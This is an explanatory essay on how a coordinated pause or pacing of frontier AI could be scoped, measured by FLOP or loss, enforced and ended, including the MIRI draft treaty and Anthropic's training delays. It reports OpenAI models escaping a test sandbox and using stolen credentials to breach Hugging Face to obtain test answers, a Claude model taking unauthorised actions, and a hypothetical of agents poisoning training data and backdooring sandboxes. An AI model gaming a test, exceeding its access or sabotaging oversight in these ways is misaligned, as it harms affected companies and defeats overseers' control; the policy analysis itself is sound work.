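# What a coordinated pause in frontier AI would stop, and what would end it

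## What a coordinated pause is and what its terms must settle

A coordinated pause in frontier AI is a halt or limit that several frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability) observe together, either by agreement or because a law requires it. The idea became widely known through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of several laboratories began asking for some kind of slowdown themselves, and much of the disagreement since then has been about what it would involve.

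Part of the difficulty is that AI development happens in stages, each with its own machines, staff and timetable, so a rule that stops one stage can leave the others running.

### How a frontier model comes to be, and where work can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a model that people already use. In practice the stages overlap and repeat. Developers first gather training material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. In pretraining, the large first stage of training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised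 chips. It is the obvious target for a pause because it has a start date and depends on chips, which governments have some power to control.

After pretraining, the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour through post-training, either by training it further on narrower material or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Post-training takes less computation than pretraining and a good deal of human labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, and less from making models bigger. A pause on pretraining alone would still allow progress from post-training and longer computation.

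Developers alternate post-training with testing until the model does what they want. Some of the tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help build a weapon. Stopping the tests would defeat the purpose of any pause meant to end on evidence, but testing has its own risks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in 2026, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about public releases would not have covered it.

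A company can also use a new model on its own projects, including building the next model. This internal use has become a large part of how developers make progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Internal use is probably the hardest stage for an outsider to see, because the model stays inside the company.

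At public release, most frontier developers give customers access to a model through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights to themselves, while some publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. After release, developers keep fine-tuning models and connecting them to new tools and data, so capabilities build up without another round of pretraining.

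### A pause, pacing, and one company's delay

The word "pause" is used for arrangements that work differently. A pause in the strict sense stops the activities listed in its text. Pacing, the term most industry leaders now prefer, means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without halting development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, defines pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, while training and technical progress continue. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes a similar position in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). He says progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments,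 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) have real costs.

A drafter needs different clauses for a pause and for pacing. A pause has to end, so its text needs a resumption condition, meaning the date, evidence or decision that lets the work start again. Pacing can go on indefinitely and needs a limit on speed. The two can overlap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Yet the legislation Amodei outlines there includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, which is a short pause on one activity.

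The dispute over words reflects a disagreement about how much time safety work needs. In September Amodei argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so on Lifland's view a domestic slowdown would not be enough, and the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Someone who expects the safety problems to be solved in eighteen months will find pacing sensible and a pause wasteful, but someone who expects them to take a decade will think pacing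 only postpones the trouble.

Unlike a coordinated pause, one company's own delay needs no agreement and no way of checking on rivals, so it can begin immediately. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had also stopped some of its training. In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January. Amodei called this a delay, while StanislavKrym (2026) called it a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic judged in June that a unilateral pause accomplishes much less than a joint one, because it changes which company leads and may leave everyone less safe if the least cautious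 developers catch up in the meantime.

### The four questions

In the same essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A pause needs a trigger only if it is conditional rather than taking effect on signature. The terms of any pause must settle what stops, what happens to existing models, what ends the pause, and who decides.

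The scope of a pause is the list of activities it stops. It has to follow the stages of development closely enough that developers can't shift work to a stage the pause doesn't cover. If a pause covers pretraining but not post-training, a developer can immediately move its researchers and chips to post-training.

Drafters can easily overlook existing models, because the phrase "stop building" seems to cover them. Suppose that one developer finishes a strong new model a week before a six-month pause on training, and its closest rival would have finished one a week after the pause began. During the pause, the first developer can use its new model to write code, run small experiments and design the next training run, while the rival has only last year's model. The first developer would be ahead when the pause ends, so a rival that foresaw this would have good reason not to sign.

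The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date. Everyone knows in advance how long the pause will last, and nobody has to trust anyone's judgement. But the date arrives whether or not the problem is any closer to a solution, and a developer can spend the interval preparing a larger training run to start as soon as the pause ends. Making the end depend on evidence ties the length of the pause to its purpose. However, if nobody can produce the evidence, a temporary measure becomes permanent, and developers who badly want to resume may settle for evidence that is easy to produce. The terms can also let a person or body decide when the pause ends, but then the difficulty is choosing who decides.

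The terms must settle who decides whether a particular experiment falls within the scope, whether the condition for resuming has been met and, in a conditional pause, whether the pause should have begun. The candidates are the developer itself, the developers as a group, an outside auditor and a government. A developer judging its own case has the most information but also the strongest reason to resume.

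### The open letter of March 2023

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause only on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It did not say how to measure power, and developers learn how capable a model is by training and testing it, so each laboratory would have had to guess beforehand whether a planned run broke the rule. The institute stated that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and it asked developers to focus their research on making current systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, among other things. Existing models would therefore stay in use and improve. At the end of the letter, the institute looked forward to an "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has and gets time to adapt.

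The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months but did not clearly state what would end it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not make finishing the protocols a condition of resuming, so a laboratory could have resumed after six months with the protocols half written and still have met its literal terms. The closest it came to such a condition was a general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It did not specify whose confidence would count or who would settle disputes. It did say the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and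 it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not act quickly.

The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. The legal analysis *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that the letter changed nothing because no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. That seems right but incomplete, and firmer terms might not have helped much in March 2023.

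Amodei has a different objection, that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". For Amodei, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so safety researchers had little to study in them. Amodei compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so time spent studying them is far more useful.

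This argument is persuasive about alignment research, at least for anyone who thinks the dangerous behaviour of strong models can't be studied in weak ones, but it is a weaker objection to the rest of the letter. The institute also wanted developers and policymakers to use the time to set up dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability rules. None of that required a more capable model. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement that the world still lacks the governance tools to slow AI down deliberately. The institute had called for some of those tools three years earlier.

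### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme

Later in 2023 two researchers published a proposal of a quite different shape. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, didn't ask for a pause at all in the immediate sense. They designed a standing arrangement that would produce pauses when tests called for them, in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
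2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, and each time one does, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers receive notice that someone has found a model with dangerous capabilities, and they pause related activities of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capabilities and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused activities only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

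A model "fails" by being able to do the dangerous thing, so the models that fail will tend to be the most capable ones. Felstead describes the second step as stopping further work on the failing model, and the third as other developers stopping work on similar models. Suppose one company's model turns out to give real help to someone making a pathogen. That company stops work on it. The scheme's most demanding feature is that a competitor training a model of about the same ability also stops, even though its own model has not failed.

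On the four questions, the scheme is strong where the open letter is weak, because it has a trigger and a resumption condition tied to the problem. Work starts again when developers have reached the safety thresholds, so a pause could last three weeks or three years, and nobody can know which when they sign. On scope, the five steps work as a template, and a drafter who adopts them has to write out the list of activities and the thresholds for each capability. The list needs the most care on existing models. Evaluators can only test a model that has already been trained, so the terms have to say whether running the failing model for customers or for the company's own engineers counts as one of the activities that stop.

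Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause, and who decides whether to pause depends on which one the parties choose. In the first, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers collectively agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to stop if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett think the mechanism is promising overall, but they single out antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors to restrict trade, as an obstacle.

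Felstead examines what that means for each version in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. A pause that each laboratory decides on for itself raises little concern, because there is no agreement. A formal pact to stop risks outright condemnation. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still cuts another firm's output. Only a statute largely removes the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. An appeal to safety might not save the other versions. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it an attack on the basic policy of the Act.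 Felstead concedes that a court might look more kindly on monitored pauses triggered by a failed test. But the terms that would make a pause hold, such as commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection, also prove that an agreement exists.

The scheme also depends on reliable tests, a weakness exposed in 2026 when the two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. OpenAI's safety policy includes a one-company pledge similar to the second step. It commits the company to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach may have crossed that line, but Nolan reported that at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI was itself judging whether its pledge applied. It did deactivate and encrypt the prototype and restrict researchers'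 access to it, which is one answer to the question about existing models, though neither founding proposal spells one out.

### From the July statement to December 2026

Soon after the breach, on 28 July 2026, employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan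 that "they don't want a pause"; they want the option of one, with a third party's support, if the time comes. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race towards an "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

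In his essay of 12 September, Amodei turned the request into a three-step plan. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and because a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. The first step is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic adopted at once. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that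 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. On 2 December VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

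## Deciding which training runs stop

A developer has to know whether a pause covers a training run before the run begins, because afterwards the model exists and somebody has to guard it or delete it. But a pause is supposed to prevent models that can do certain dangerous things, and nobody learns what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. Drafters have tried four approaches to this problem: comparing a planned run with a named model, setting limits on the capabilities that tests reveal, counting the computation a run will use, and stopping any run that resembles a model that has already failed a test.

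### Naming a model, or measuring what it can do

The open letter of 2023 set its limit in the simplest way, by naming a model, GPT-4. The one real advantage of a named model is that everybody can run the same tests on it. Before a run starts, though, a developer can only compare its plans with what it knows about the named model, which won't be much if a rival built it. After the run it can compare test results, but the terms need to say which tests, because a new model might write better code than GPT-4 and give worse medical answers. The developer of the named model may also keep updating it under the same name, which changes the limit. A drafter can fix these problems by specifying one version and a list of tests with pass marks, but the rule is then a limit on measured capability and no longer needs to name a model.

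Amodei's proposed legislation includes a limit of that kind. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This is the right target, but the rule can only apply once a model has reached a threshold. Testing saved copies of the model partway through training helps, since the developer can stop as soon as a copy reaches one. But those tests will tend to understate the risk, because an unfinished model hasn't yet had the post-training that brings out much of its capability.

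In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss, which gives an earlier reading. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly a raw model, before any post-training, predicts text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how laboratories could each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. A developer can watch the loss during a run and stop at the limit. It can also use smaller runs to estimate beforehand roughly what loss a big run will reach.

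Those estimates assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and lately they haven't. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, calculates from OpenAI's figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, a limit that looked a year away on the old trend would arrive in under two months. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a fairly mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research gains and much more computing at about the same time. If so, the jump may not last, but it would still have invalidated a limit set in 2025 by extending the old trend.

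Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for research but doubts it would work as a limit. One objection, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, and so evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. Kaplan would keep loss and also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Developers can measure these last three only after training.

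### Counting operations, and the MIRI draft

Counting the computation in a training run doesn't require predicting what the model will be able to do. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A developer has to work out that total in advance to book the chips, and an inspector can check it roughly by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they will run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide limit on computation, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

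Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked the idea out in far more detail. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they want governments to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe to do so, potentially for decades. Their draft has the United States and China leading a coalition of states, with these limits:

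- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP but below those limits need written approval, before they start, from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
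- Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) must sit in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and move the chips.

These thresholds are very low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier" model at 10²⁶. The authors replied that they had concentrated on safety analysis. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, so they chose a level well below the current frontier. They admit they are gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little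 to train a superintelligence with the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts.

The higher thresholds now look much too high for a pause. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. If that figure counts every stage of training, a pause that used California's threshold would miss most of them. McCandlish also said that people tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models use, so outside estimates may be a poor basis for enforcing a limit.

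The limit on unmonitored hardware is meant to make cheating slow. A secret run on a legal cluster of 16 H100s at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At full speed it could in theory pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven minutes, so monthly inspections would be useless there.

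Under the draft, a developer needs approval before starting a training run. It must hand over all its training code, give inspectors supervised access to all its training data, and estimate the total FLOP, which is used to decide whether the run may start. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Once the run is under way, the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if it shows worrying capabilities. A run that breaks the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

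The draft by Scher and colleagues also sets out how to count operations. Chips can work with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and each operation takes less work with short ones. Inspectors would use either the raw number of operations or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by switching formats.

### How a fixed limit weakens

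A limit in FLOP caps the computation in a training run, but the capability that computation produces keeps growing as researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after two years a legal run at their draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods, which is three times what DeepSeek-V3 took.

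The latest published figure is close to that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses an efficiency gain of 3.22× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. Over two years, that comes to about 10.4×, with an interval of 2.4× to 46×. The figure is only indirect evidence about training, because it comes from the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper also includes an older estimate for training itself, which found that the pretraining computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, or 7.2× over two years.

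Other estimates are much further apart. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the yearly fall in the least training computation any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score. This includes gains from post-training and from learning from stronger models, which pretraining estimates leave out. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought 60× was too high but 3× was too low. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates only about 1.6× a year, but with the data and the model's size held fixed. That may exclude most of the gains, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests they may come mostly from better data.

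| Yearly gain | Where it comes from | Gain after two years | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2.6× | 9.8 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 9× | 4.2 |
| 3.22× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 10.4× | 3.9 |
| 60× | MIRI | 3,600× | 1.1 |

The row a drafter should plan on depends on what developers can still do during the pause. If they can keep cleaning their data and learning from existing models, the low estimates are too low for this purpose. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is severalfold a year and possibly tenfold or more, and it seems safer to assume a figure nearer ten than three.

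Even a leaky limit would still slow growth a lot. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Combined with the 3.22× yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this makes the effective size of frontier runs grow about 16× a year. A cap on training computation would reduce that growth to 3.22× a year.

Stopping runs from growing might also take away some of the 3.22×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. If many efficiency gains come from making runs bigger, those gains would slow. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this, because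 the evidence is partly extrapolation and concerns pretraining, while much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

The training limit could be lowered every year to offset better algorithms, but the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall with it. If algorithms improved 3× a year, the hardware limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible, so their draft also restricts some AI research. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by 7.2×, about two years' worth of progress. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless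 the United States and China both approved it.

### Splitting a run, moving the work, and copying a stronger model

A developer could try to get around a FLOP limit by spreading one run over many small groups of chips, each under the hardware limit. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections, or work together on the same job, and it forbids rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. A developer could also train up to just below the limit, stop, and call the next stretch a new run. The draft treats that stretch as post-training, which has a much lower cap. A developer could still do many small post-training runs in a row, each of them legal, so the terms should add up all the computation that has gone into a model over its whole life.

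Moving effort into post-training is a bigger problem, because it needs no trickery. Kaplan made the point with figures reported by 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's composite capability score they get 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

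Kaplan also argues that the shift could make models less safe. The extra effort would go into reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anyone drafting a pause on pretraining should take this argument seriously, even though it comes from a competitor of the company whose proposal Kaplan is criticising. A separate cap on post-training, like MIRI's, addresses much of the problem, but it doesn't cover methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts or more computation when the model answers.

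Distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs, may be the way around a compute limit that takes the least compute, because the small model builds on training the stronger one has already had. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, so on that wording the compute the stronger model uses to write the examples doesn't count towards the total. Stronger models are easy to find. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed in mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them.

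Their draft does have a partial answer. The approved list of techniques covers ways of generating data, and inspectors can look at the training data, so they could refuse a run that learns from a stronger model. But this applies only above 10²² FLOP, so anyone who distilled a useful model with less than that would not break any rule.

### Stopping models similar to one that failed

Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test at one company also stops work elsewhere, needs a way to decide which models at other companies are similar. Models can be similar in their pretraining, their computation or their capabilities, and similarity in one doesn't guarantee similarity in the others. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but very different capabilities. If o1 had failed a test, a rule based on loss would also have stopped work on GPT-4o, while a rule based on test scores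 probably wouldn't have.

Developers also keep most of the relevant facts to themselves. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share their loss data. OpenAI did publish its own, but Cotra and Denain explain that it measured the loss on a held-out sample of its own code. Another company can't produce a comparable number without that sample. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's reply included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. If an OpenAI model had failed a dangerous capability test in October, OpenAI could hardly have asked whether Anthropic's September model was similar without knowing that model existed.

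One critic of the scheme argued that without a way to measure how similar two models are, nobody can say what other developers have to stop, and called this probably the biggest obstacle apart from the quality of the tests. The critic wanted a register, ideally run by regulators, that would record each model's capabilities, architecture and use, and require disclosure before training and before release. Officials could then see before a run starts that two projects have similar designs, but not whether both models will develop the same dangerous skill. A cautious rule would therefore have to stop the similar project first and test its model during the pause.

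The main attraction of a shared auditor is that it could compare models in private. The same critic doubted that there would ever be just one auditor. Auditing makes money, so competitors would enter the market, and developers would look for an auditor whose tests were loose enough to leave room for their own opinions. The auditors would then have to agree on what counts as similar, and each would have a business reason to prefer a narrow definition.

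### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic needed none of these definitions when it held back a run in November 2026, because it was stopping only itself. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company had decided its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that the delay was mainly to improve both, including the security around the model's weights. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

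Much of Anthropic's work continued during the pretraining delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept the models they already had. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other projects. Capabilities research also continued, though Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for that research.

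Pretraining can restart in January, but Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to ABC News. This is better than setting only a date, because the company has publicly tied the restart to its safety progress. But the test is Anthropic's own satisfaction, which no outsider can check.

The company's earlier pause had a more concrete purpose. Nolan reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where models train and take tests. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and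 privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria. An outsider with access could check whether the monitoring was running.

Some readers wondered whether the November delay was really a pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Four days later, Kaplan's article gave that suspicion some support. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model from November with a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, and it scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. So the company did have a strong new model when it put off the next one, but that doesn't show the delay was fake. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would come forward if it were, and moving 100 people off frontier work is a large sacrifice whatever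 the timing.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

Several companies could not safely copy Anthropic's wording, "the next model", into a joint agreement. Pausing the next model would barely delay a developer that had just finished one but would greatly delay a developer that was about to start, and only the developers know which position they are in.

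## Limiting the use of new models inside the company

If a pause covers only public release, a developer can't give customers its new model, but its engineers can still use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for a successor. If the company also keeps training models, it could end a six-month pause with a far stronger model than the one it held back.

Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Under that pause alone, its researchers could still use each new model as soon as it was finished. Anthropic restricts internal use separately, and only for 14 days at a time.

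The same report mentions a finding by METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, that the models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI help. The figure covers one company and all the AI help its researchers get, from old and new models. It therefore suggests how much a ban on all internal AI help might slow research, but banning only the newest model would slow it much less.

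Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's report to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. The internal models averaged about 5 points higher on AECI, a capability index, or 5.4 points higher counting the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public Fable model. The withdrawal is a small example of a release pause, in which the public loses access while the company's own work continues.

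In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects this gap to grow even without a pause. To release a model, a company has to build misuse filters and a user interface, satisfy its lawyers, and train the model in skills such as slide design that its researchers may not need. This work delays the next model. If the company thinks it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first, it may stop releasing anything close to its best. In that case, a pause on release alone would ban releases that the leading developers were already losing interest in making.

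Internal use can also do harm that is hard to undo. Patel describes a group of misaligned agents inside a data centre that poison the training data for future models and leave backdoors in the sandboxes meant to contain them. A flaw that a model introduces into its successor might go unnoticed for a long time.

### The waiting period Amodei proposed

In his November essay, Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or understanding what was happening. Models can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks they may be able to soon and that no company should let them. He proposed a waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two ends.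 It would work like this:

1. A company finishes training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, the company may not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.
3. Its researchers carry on with the models they already had.
4. When the period ends, they may use the new model too. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

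Under the proposal, researchers may use older models for any activity, so the rule's drafter has to separate safe research activities from unsafe ones only for the newest model, and only for a few months. Amodei called the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

Anthropic's own version is much shorter. When the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it keeps that model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Staff may still use the model to work on safety and security during that time, Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

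The exemption could matter a good deal, because a complete ban on using new models would also slow security work. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding. But the exemption also lets Anthropic's staff run the new model from the first day, and whether they comply depends on what they ask it to do.

### How research carries on during a wait

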